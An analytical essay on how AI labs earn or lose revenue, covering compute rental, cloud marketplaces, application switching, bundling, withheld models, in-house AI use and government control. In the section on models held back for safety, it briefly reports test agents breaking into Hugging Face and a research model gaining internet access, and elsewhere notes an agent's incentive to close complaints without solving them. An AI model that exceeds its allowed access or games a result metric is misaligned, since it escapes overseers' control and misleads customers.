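A compute owner that sells AI can take revenue from a lab directly. Google rented SpaceX's GPUs to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. If a business using that service would otherwise have bought from Anthropic, Google's lease keeps compute from Anthropic and also takes a customer from it.

Compute owners without a frontier model can sell access to an open-weight one. Dylan Patel says anyone with a rack of recent Nvidia chips can download Kimi's weights, offer the model on OpenRouter and earn more than the compute costs. An owner won't rent compute to a lab for less than it could earn by serving Kimi, so a better open-weight model can raise a frontier lab's costs while also taking some of its customers.

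Labs could reduce their dependence on compute owners by acquiring their own compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's plans to set up its own data centers, and Dylan Patel says OpenAI is preparing its own chips. But Anthropic will still rent most of the compute it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

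### What cloud marketplaces take

Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services let their customers buy AI models on the same bill as storage and computing. In 2023, 11% of Anthropic's revenue came through these marketplaces. The share rose to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* ("Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes a weak spot"). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts it at 48% for the first half of 2026. At 2025's average fee of about 16%, the platforms would have kept about $1.25 billion in those six months. Anthropic counts the full customer payment as revenue, so these fees reduce its profit but not its reported revenue.

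OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft has had a much larger effect on revenue. When a customer spends $1 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents as revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In the revenue chain, c is therefore about 20% on these sales. Microsoft presumably spends some of the other 80 cents on running the models, so not all of it is profit. Peterson reports that an amendment in April 2026 ended Microsoft's revenue-sharing payments to OpenAI, though OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft part of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Unless another payment has replaced the 20 cents, a business could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft without adding to OpenAI's revenue.

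Marketplaces can also bring in revenue that a lab would not otherwise earn. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that the platforms' sales teams reach more customers than any one company could. Ignoring the cost of serving customers, a lab that pays a 16% fee comes out ahead if more than 16% of its marketplace sales would not have happened otherwise. That seems likely for a company as young as Anthropic, since many large businesses already have contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

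The larger risk comes from the platforms' other interests. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its compute, sell its models and compete with it. They can see its prices and terms, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could influence how they allocate compute and which models they promote. They also collect customers' payments, and at the end of 2025 they were handling 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

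### Applications that own the customer

An application company can take revenue from a lab by switching models. Suppose the legal-software company in the earlier example charges $50 for a contract review and spends $5 of that on tokens. It then switches to a rival model that does the same work for $1. The law firm still pays $50 for the same review, perhaps without knowing about the switch. The application company keeps an extra $4, and the first lab loses all $5.

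The application company can do this because it controls what the law firm would find hard to replace: the customer contract, the stored documents, the links to other software and the interface that the lawyers have learned. The lab supplies a component that the lawyers may never see. But the application company can switch models only if another one is good enough. A lab with the only model that reviews contracts reliably could charge much more than $5.

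Some companies replace an outside model with their own. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, worked with OpenAI before deciding to develop its own models. Peterson reports that Figure wanted models specific to its robots and saw OpenAI's aims as too broad for that. Cursor, whose coding tool can route requests among different developers' models, signed a merger agreement with SpaceX in 2026. The agreement gives SpaceX, which has its own models, a reason to move Cursor's users to them, although it would risk losing programmers who prefer Claude or GPT.

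Dylan Patel thinks application companies have captured very little value so far. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect them to capture more. As Narayanan and Kapur summarize their argument, value will go to hardware suppliers, because compute is scarce, and to the companies that use models in their work, because organizing that work is harder than obtaining a model. Both views could be right, since many businesses are only beginning to reorganize their work around AI.

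#### How competition between applications affects the lab

Competition between application companies can help or hurt the lab that supplies them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of one AI provider and two companies that build competing products on its technology. Each company pays the provider to fine-tune the AI model (train it further on the company's own data) and pays again each time customers use the result. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, have fine-tuned OpenAI's models on legal data to make assistants for lawyers.

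Policies that increase price competition between the two application companies can raise their profits and lower the provider's. Lower prices reduce what a company earns from improving its product, so it has less reason to pay for fine-tuning. By contrast, policies that increase competition over quality always raise the provider's profit and lower the application companies' profits. Each company has to improve its product to keep up with the other, and it buys what it needs to do so from the provider.

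If the economic model is right, a lab should want its customers to compete on quality, so law or medicine may suit it better than a market where buyers choose the cheapest acceptable chatbot. But the results concern profit, and with only one provider, neither company can switch labs. A company that could switch might compete on quality by moving to a better or cheaper AI model from another lab, and then the original lab would not gain.

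### Companies that earn from AI without selling models

Google, Microsoft and Meta can profit from AI even if nobody pays for a model. Suppose an advertising company earns $200 billion a year, and a model that chooses better ads increases this by 3%. The company gains $6 billion, all of which it reports as advertising revenue. If it built the model itself, nobody reports any model revenue. If it rented the model from a lab for $500 million, the lab receives a twelfth of the gain.

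Software companies can similarly hide AI's value by including AI in a product that customers already buy. Suppose a business pays $30 a month per employee for office software and $20 more for an AI assistant from a lab. The software company adds its own assistant and raises its price to $33, so the business drops the lab's assistant. For each employee, the business saves $17 a month, the software company takes in $3 more, and the lab loses $20. Employees may use AI as much as before, but the only revenue it now brings in is the extra $3 paid for office software.

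Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace, so the AI seems to cost the customer nothing extra. Narayanan and Kapur describe this bundling as a serious disadvantage for OpenAI and Anthropic. A standalone lab has to persuade the same customer to approve a new expense, while Microsoft can add AI when the customer renews an existing contract. The lab may also rent its compute from the company it competes with.

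Integrated companies can tolerate much lower model prices than a standalone lab. Google could give a model away if doing so brought in enough advertising or cloud business. If all frontier developers were like Google, the industry could report little model revenue and still pay for its research. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fund their research.

The gains to Google, Microsoft and Meta from bundling AI are hard to measure because their advertising and software sales would probably have grown without AI. They also sell AI directly. Google would be unlikely to pay SpaceX $11 billion a year for extra compute unless businesses were paying for Gemini Enterprise or Google expected them to. Bundling is a reason to expect the standalone labs' share of AI income to shrink, but it does not mean that paid AI services will disappear.

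### What users gain

Dylan Patel believes most of the value of AI has gone to its users. His examples are the trading firm Jane Street, one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and Meta, which according to rumor once supplied as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. Jane Street can use a model to find profitable trades, and Meta can use one to improve its ad-selection software or keep people on its apps longer. Patel says both companies make far more from the models than Anthropic does.

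He gives no figures for either company's gains, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast on which he spoke. He compares Jane Street's gains with Anthropic's profit, which is easy to exceed because Anthropic spends most of its revenue on compute. Suppose Jane Street pays $100 million for tokens and gains $150 million from them before subtracting that payment, and Anthropic makes $15 million of profit on the sale. Jane Street is $50 million better off, more than three times Anthropic's profit, but Anthropic has still received two-thirds of the value as revenue. The examples show that big customers can gain a lot from AI, but not that labs capture little of what those customers gain.

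Some of these gains also come at someone else's expense. If a trading firm uses a faster model to buy shares moments before another firm does, much of its profit is the other firm's loss. If both firms get the same model, neither may profit from its speed. A lab could respond by selling exclusive access. Suppose a faster model would earn one trading firm $100 million a year if no competitor had it, but would earn each of ten firms only $2 million a year if all ten had it. The lab could charge one firm almost $100 million a year, or all ten firms less than $20 million a year in total.

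OpenAI may be doing something similar. Dylan Patel says Jane Street has an exclusive contract for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6. A lab that charges more to the customer who values speed most can raise f, the share of value that users pay, without raising prices for everyone. This works best when the customer's gain depends on having something its competitors lack. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has no reason of this kind to pay for exclusivity, because its patients benefit just as much if other hospitals use the same model.

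### How labs can move into other businesses

Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to escape commoditization by "moving up the stack", from models toward the products and services that customers use directly. Peterson examines several ways to do this, along with other sources of income.

| Source of income | What it has earned so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code | Most of OpenAI's revenue; for Claude Code, a run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026 | Software companies that already have the customers and their data |
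| Advertising | More than $100 million a year at OpenAI within six weeks of its pilot | Anthropic does not sell ads |
| Engineers who install AI for customers | No revenue figure in Peterson | Labor costs and other investors' claims on the profits |
| Agents sold as workers | No revenue figure in Narayanan and Kapur | Customers' fear of dependence |
| Payment by result | Still mostly a proposal at the labs | Measuring the result |
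| Royalties and ownership stakes | Terms mostly undisclosed | The partner may own the product |

#### Products and advertising

Products already make up a large part of the labs' income. ChatGPT has long brought in more than OpenAI's API. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Claude Code's run rate in February above $2.5 billion. That was more than a sixth of Anthropic's total at the time. A product can keep customers better than an API because it accumulates their conversation history, documents and custom instructions. People also get used to a particular assistant. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back.

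Customers' most important records, however, often remain in software from companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where labs have little access to them. Labs have also struggled to get outside developers to build on their products. Narayanan and Kapur call OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT unsuccessful and say plugins for Claude have created little reason to stay with it. If businesses insist on open standards for connecting agents to their data, they could change labs without rebuilding everything.

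OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. That was about 0.4% of its total revenue run rate. Advertising could become important for consumer products because it brings in revenue from people who would not pay for a subscription. But the company would depend on advertisers' budgets, which Google, Meta and Amazon already compete for.

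#### Services and digital workers

Many businesses need help before they can use AI at scale. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 forward-deployed engineers by the end of 2027. These engineers work with customers to install AI systems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a majority-owned company for similar work. Investors in that company are reportedly due a minimum return of 17.5%, with a cap on their profits, so OpenAI will not keep everything the company earns.

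Even a very successful service business might be too small to justify the labs' valuations. In Peterson's main scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic would each need more than $300 billion of yearly cash flow after ten years. He compares this with the consulting firm Accenture, which had $10.9 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2025. A business of that size would supply about 3% of what each lab needs. The engineers may still be worth their cost if they persuade customers to buy more tokens.

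Selling agents as "digital workers" would let labs draw on companies' wage budgets, which are far larger than their software budgets. Narayanan and Kapur identify Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major lab. An agent that works with every team would learn how the whole company operates, including things nobody has written down. If the company could not transfer that knowledge to another agent, Anthropic could raise the price and the company would have little choice but to pay. Customers can foresee this, and Narayanan and Kapur expect them to resist digital workers more than any other AI product.

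#### Results, royalties and ownership

A lab that charged for results could earn more when its model was more useful. If an agent saved a company $1 million, the lab might take 10% of the savings instead of a few thousand dollars for tokens. Morningstar quotes an analyst who expects customers to move toward paying for completed tasks. But the lab and the customer have to agree on what counts as a result. If a lab charges for each customer complaint that its agent resolves, it has an incentive to close complaints without solving them, and the customer has an incentive to combine several problems into one. Narayanan and Kapur think labs don't yet know enough about their customers' businesses to prevent this.

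Royalties and ownership stakes could give labs a share of discoveries that are worth far more than the tokens used to make them. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find a cheaper way to make a protein. GPT-5 proposed experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the resulting method cut production costs by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives any of the income, so OpenAI may be earning a share of the sales or only the usual payment for tokens.

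Labs can also try to own the whole process. Anthropic bought the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio in 2026, and Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off from Google DeepMind, develops its own drug candidates. A successful drug could bring in billions of dollars, but the developer must first pay for years of tests and regulatory approval, and many candidates fail. OpenAI instead has a stake in Thrive Holdings. It could receive dividends or sell the stake at a profit, but as a minority owner it would not count Thrive's sales as its own revenue.

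#### Larger sales, thinner margins

Peterson warns that moving into services could raise a lab's share of customer spending while lowering the fraction of its revenue that it keeps. Suppose the lab that sells $5 of tokens for a contract review keeps $3.25, a 65% margin. It then replaces the legal-software company and sells the review itself for $50. Its revenue rises tenfold, but it must also pay lawyers to check the work, salespeople to find law firms, and insurers to cover mistakes. It keeps $5 if these and its other costs leave a 10% margin, but only $2.50 if they leave 5%, which is less than it kept when it sold only tokens.

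Software products may avoid this problem. Narayanan and Kapur note that business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. AI products cost more to provide because every use requires compute. Anthropic's gross margin is already close to 75%, so moving from selling tokens to selling software might protect its margin more than increase it.

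A lab that enters its customers' markets gives them a reason to leave. A legal-software company, for example, has little interest in buying tokens from a lab that wants to replace it, and it can buy them from another lab. If five such companies each spend $100 million a year on tokens and all of them switch, the lab's own legal product has to bring in $500 million a year to replace the lost revenue.

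## Models withheld from sale or used in-house

A lab earns nothing from a model it does not sell, however capable the model is. In 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Mathematicians got a solution, but customers cannot pay to use a model that is kept inside the company. In the revenue chain, V can stay flat for those customers while the lab's best model keeps improving.

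A lab may hold a model back because it is dangerous, or because keeping it gives the lab an advantage over rivals. A lab may also offer every model for sale but use most of its chips for research, which leaves fewer to serve customers.

### Models held back for safety

A lab loses the most revenue from holding a model back when rivals catch up in the meantime. In the earlier example of a $100 task, a lab could charge up to $6 for a model that succeeds 95% of the time when its rival's succeeds 90% of the time. It could charge up to $10 for an unreleased model that succeeds 99% of the time. If the rival reaches 94% while the lab waits, the limit for the model on sale drops to $2. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the labs were "clearly not releasing their best models", so their revenue per megawatt could stall or fall as other models became competitive again.

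One of Patel's examples was a model that Anthropic's safety assessment calls Model 2, which many people believed to be the next version of Mythos. Patel said even Mythos was "not allowed to be out", and complained that outsiders couldn't use it for some work, such as making inference faster. In November, after he made these comments, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale.

His other example was OpenAI's Astra, which went on sale within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, the company slowed development because agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial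 and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) tracks the GPUs used for reinforcement learning. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. (These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as many GPUs as Astra-class models.) OpenAI had therefore delayed a product without freeing much compute to sell.

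OpenAI had launched Astra to the public by September 11, about five weeks after the new restrictions. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Astra used so much compute that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. A shortage of chips, rather than safety, now limited sales, and every 100,000 people OpenAI turned away would have paid $240 million over a year.

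OpenAI stopped work again from September 20 to October 1, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

Neither pause took existing models off the market, so any lost revenue came from delays to later releases. OpenAI's run rate was around $40 billion in August, and its reported goal of $70 billion by the end of December required growth of about 13% a month. At that pace, a delay of 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses, would leave revenue about 10% below plan, half of the 20% shortfall reported for November. The actual effect was probably smaller, because much of the company's research continued during the pauses.

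### Models kept for a competitive advantage

A lab can use its best model to build the next one. If rivals and customers have only an older model, the lab's research may move faster than theirs and its lead may grow. Patel asked why Anthropic, once AI was greatly accelerating AI research, would not keep its best model six months ahead of anything it sold. He expected safety and regulation to explain part of such a gap and competitive advantage the rest. If AI doubled the pace of progress, a model six months behind would be as far behind as a year-old model is today.

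Anthropic has a motive to withhold models from sale or use them in-house. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He summarizes the company as expecting to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

A lab gains little by withholding a model if a rival already sells an equally good one. Suppose immediate release would bring in $10 billion over six months but shorten the lab's lead by two months, because rivals could study the model and use it in their own research. The lab should withhold the model only if each month of lead is worth more than $5 billion. If a rival already sells an equally good model, other developers can use that instead, so the lab gives up the $10 billion and protects almost none of its lead.

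A lab therefore benefits from withholding a model only if it has a clear lead, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have one in late 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, at the same list price. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that they may still have kept stronger models in-house for some months. OpenAI can also benefit from a scarce capability without keeping all of it to itself. Patel says it divides its Ultrafast service, a high-speed version of its models, between its own staff and outside customers.

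### Compute moved from customers to research

Patel estimates that labs use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for development and 40% for inference that earns revenue. Research means testing new architectures, mixtures of training data and other ideas. Development means training the model that the lab will release. Patel says the main training run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when Anthropic had gigawatts of capacity.

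Patel expects the share of compute used for inference, or serving customers, to fall, though most people expect it to rise. If a megawatt costs $12.5 million a year and earns $35 million when it serves customers, a lab must use 36% of its compute for inference to cover its whole compute bill. If a megawatt earns $65 million, 19% is enough. The lab could still use 40% for inference and pay the extra profit to shareholders, but Patel thinks its executives and directors would rather spend the money on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work, because they expect AGI to be far more profitable.

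A lab's revenue can grow even as its inference share falls. At $35 million per megawatt, a lab with 5 gigawatts that uses 40% of them for customers earns $70 billion a year. With 20 gigawatts, a 20% share and $65 million per megawatt, it would earn $260 billion. Keeping the share at 40% would double that to $520 billion, assuming the lab could find the customers without lowering its prices.

Patel cites Anthropic's growth as evidence that the shift has begun. In January 2026 the company added less compute than in December, but its revenue growth rose sharply. By August it was still adding compute every month but no longer adding $25 billion of annualized revenue a month, so he infers that more of the new compute was going to research. The $25 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the run rates in Peterson's list, which rose by an average of about $11 billion a month between February and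 May.

The inference is also weak because revenue per megawatt can fall even if chips are used as before. Prices dropped that summer, many businesses moved to cheaper models, and Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that research takes most of the compute. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on serving customers and on compute for research and development in the first half of the year. Only a fifth of that went to serving customers, which is half the share Patel estimated, although it does not show whether the share was falling.

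#### Why labs may have to keep serving customers

Expensive compute could reverse the trend. The table shows the share of compute that must serve customers for revenue to cover the compute bill, excluding other costs.

| Yearly cost of a megawatt | Yearly revenue from a megawatt that serves customers | Share that must serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | $35 million | 36% |
| $12.5 million | $65 million | 19% |
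| $30 million | $65 million | 46% |
| $50 million | $100 million | 50% |

The last row uses Patel's figures for a future in which safety concerns do not slow the labs and they outbid everyone else for compute. The labs would then have to use more of it for customers than they do now, unless investors paid the difference or most of their compute came from older, cheaper contracts. Patel partly accepts this, saying that the only reason for a lab to have so much inference compute is to pay for more training.

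Investors could also object. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, imagined a publicly traded lab with 20 gigawatts that raises the share used for training from 60% to 70%. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, the lab would give up $200 billion a year, and he expected its shareholders to ask why.

Anthropic's outside shareholders could ask the company to sell a model it had withheld, but they could do little to force a sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its board to weigh the interests of shareholders against those of other people and the company's stated mission.

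Anthropic's lenders and suppliers have more power because it has to pay them. Mowshowitz puts its funds on hand in October at $131 billion, enough to support several quarters of heavy research spending but less than a sixth of its commitments. A lab in this position can favor research for a while, but if it neglects paying customers for too long, it may lose the compute it needs both to serve them and to do research.

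### How much AI the labs use themselves

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the API prices that customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The company's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days, none of which would be revenue. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

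In-house use has grown much faster than sales. Emberson tracks the same researchers in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use at OpenAI rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

OpenAI researchers' total use of its models, valued at list prices, was probably still small compared with the company's revenue. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (an invented number) and their average use was three times the median, the total would be $1.8 billion a year, less than 5% of the company's August revenue run rate. If use kept doubling every month for six more months, the total would reach $115 billion a year, nearly three times that run rate, though OpenAI would probably run short of chips first.

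List price is a poor measure of what this use costs OpenAI. If OpenAI's gross margin were 65% to 85%, the range of the two estimates for Anthropic, serving tokens listed at $2,400 would cost it between $360 and $840. OpenAI forgoes the full $2,400 in revenue only if it could have sold the same tokens to someone else at that price. That was more plausible in September, when it was turning away subscribers, than it would be if it had spare chips.

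The tokens could be worth more or less than their list price. Researchers don't pay for them, so they may use them on work that nobody would buy. Udinmwen reports that agents failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But if $600,000 of tokens helps a researcher halve the cost of inference, the company could save billions. The benefit would appear in later accounts as lower costs or as sales of a better model.

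### Developers without a product

Safe Superintelligence has chosen to have no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others started the company in June 2024 to build safe AI that is far more capable than people. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying that safe superintelligence would be the company's first product and "it will not do anything else up until then". Investors valued the company at $5 billion that September, and The Decoder reports that the valuation rose more than sixfold within months, although the company had no product or stated business model.

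As of November 26, 2026, it had still released no model, API, product, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It announced a partnership with Nvidia in July. An investor's secondhand claim raised expectations of an August launch, which did not happen. FutureSearch now gives a 3% chance that it will release or announce anything before 2027, down from 38% in August.

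Sutskever has since softened his position, saying that even a direct path to superintelligence would involve gradual release. If superintelligence takes many years to build, the company may need a product sooner. An earlier release would also show how safe the system is in use and give the public time to prepare. Until it releases a product, the company can keep working only as long as investors fund it.

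### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

Most withheld capability reaches customers later, either in the same model or in its successor. If a lab keeps every new model to itself for six months before selling it, its revenue follows the path it would have taken anyway, half a year late. Revenue that would have tripled every year still triples every year, but at any given date it is 42% lower than it would have been without the delay.

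A lab that delays selling a model loses more revenue if a rival sells the same capability first. If the price of a new capability drops by 66% a quarter, as Roodman and Bye found, a lab that enters the market two quarters after its rival would face about 12% of the original price. It can still sell the model, but it has missed the months in which customers would have paid the most.

Some models may never be safe to sell to everyone. Better training or monitoring may reduce the risk that a model misbehaves, perhaps enough to sell it. But when the danger comes from an ability customers want, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, a safe version may be worth much less to them. The lab could sell the full version to a few vetted organizations, but it would need to charge them very high prices to replace the revenue from a mass market. A government could also forbid the sale.

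A lab might also keep lengthening the delay before it sells its models because its internal models were improving ever faster. Customers would fall further behind the lab each year, even if the models they could buy kept getting better. The lab might eventually prefer to use its best models to develop drugs or trade shares rather than sell access to them. If that worked, it could become very rich while its revenue from AI customers stayed small.

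## Nationalization and other state control

A government can keep a model off the market even when its developer wants to sell it. It can also buy the developer, become its main customer, set its prices or take some of its shares. The table applies such measures to a hypothetical developer with yearly sales of $100 billion and costs of $40 billion. It keeps costs fixed for simplicity, although a lab with fewer customers would need less compute.

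| Measure | Developer's revenue | Profit | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $60 billion | Shareholders |
| Takeover, and the state keeps selling the models | $100 billion | $60 billion | The state |
| Takeover, and the state keeps the models for itself | None; the state budget covers the $40 billion | None | Nobody |
| Contract that pays costs plus 8% | $43.2 billion | $3.2 billion | Shareholders |
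| Price cap that halves prices, with no change in usage | $50 billion | $10 billion | Shareholders |
| Export ban that ends a fifth of sales | $80 billion | $40 billion | Shareholders |
| State holds 5% of the shares | $100 billion | $60 billion | Shareholders $57 billion, the state $3 billion |

A government equity stake in a lab changes who owns the profit but doesn't change sales. A takeover probably would, because a government that seized a lab for security reasons would want to control who could use its models. If it stopped selling access and funded the lab from its own budget, the models could keep improving while the reported revenue disappeared.

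### Full takeover

The American government can seize almost any private property, including a company's shares, if it pays "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each and the government takes control by seizing them all and paying the shareholders $200 million. The shareholders might then sue for more.

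Nationalizing Anthropic would be expensive, since the company was worth more than $1.6 trillion on its first afternoon of trading. Shortly before the listing, Porcaro thought the government might get it for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. Compensation based on the share price would depend on what investors expected the company to earn. A developer that missed its revenue targets would therefore be cheaper to nationalize, even if its models were just as capable.

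### A state-run project

A government could also organize frontier AI development itself and hire private labs as contractors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a project of this kind in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might come to resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Defense contracts often repay a company's costs and add a fee. Under such a contract, with $40 billion of costs and an 8% fee, the developer in the table would receive $43.2 billion. Its revenue would fall by 57% and its profit by 95%. Its revenue would then depend on its spending. Doing the same work for $20 billion would reduce revenue to $21.6 billion, while spending $80 billion would raise it to $86.4 billion, whether or not the models improved.

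Revenue falls so sharply in this example because the developer starts with a 60% profit margin, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has come close to. If a government had paid Anthropic its operating expenses plus 8% in the third quarter of 2026, the company would have received $18.9 billion, more than the $17 billion its customers paid. OpenAI's costs in the first quarter were more than two and a half times its revenue, so the same terms would have nearly tripled that revenue. A government would probably refuse to repay some of those costs, such as advertising or serving free users, but a state contract could still raise the revenue of a lab that was losing money.

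A lab's reported revenue would also depend on its legal form. A private contractor reports the government's payments as revenue. If the same researchers worked for a government agency, the agency would report only spending, as the Manhattan Project did.

### The state as a buyer

If the state were the only permitted buyer of a model, it could pay little more than the model's running cost, because the developer would have nobody else to sell to, and f in the revenue chain would be very low. No American lab is restricted to selling to the state. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A year later, Anthropic was earning about $200 million a day from all its customers.

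The Pentagon could still threaten much larger sales. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed it to require that AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused on February 26 because it wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred defense contractors from using Claude on government contracts (Fortune, 2026).

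A contractor with both military and civilian work might then drop Claude altogether to avoid using two systems. Companies with no military work might also hesitate. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic has not shown how much revenue it lost. In court, it said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Its prospectus says it "may experience material revenue losses", which Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes without a dollar amount. Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage when it asked the court for quick relief, and a prospectus has to disclose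 what might go wrong. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February and May, so any lost sales were small compared with its growth.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which relied on two separate laws and which Anthropic challenged in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its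 systems.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

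### Rules on price and access

A price cap lowers f directly, and customers keep the difference. A government can get a similar result by claiming part of a lab's capacity. The lab in the earlier compute example earned $20 billion by serving customers with 400 megawatts. Suppose the state takes 100 of those megawatts for its own work and pays the lab's cost of $12 million each. The lab's revenue drops to $16.2 billion, and a quarter of its chips earn no profit, even though its models are unchanged and all its chips are in use.

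The American measures of 2026 mostly concerned early access to models. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that asks labs to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, notes that the order rejects licensing and makes the review voluntary. It adds that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access anyway.

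A 30-day review costs a lab nothing if it overlaps with the lab's own safety tests. It matters more if it delays a release while a foreign rival is free to proceed. At the rate of price decline Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities, a lab that releases a month late would enter the market at about 70% of the original price.

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The limit cannot have lasted long, because American businesses were buying GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

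In September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those steps raise a lab's costs but do not reduce its sales unless an auditor's findings delay a model.

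### Limits on release and export

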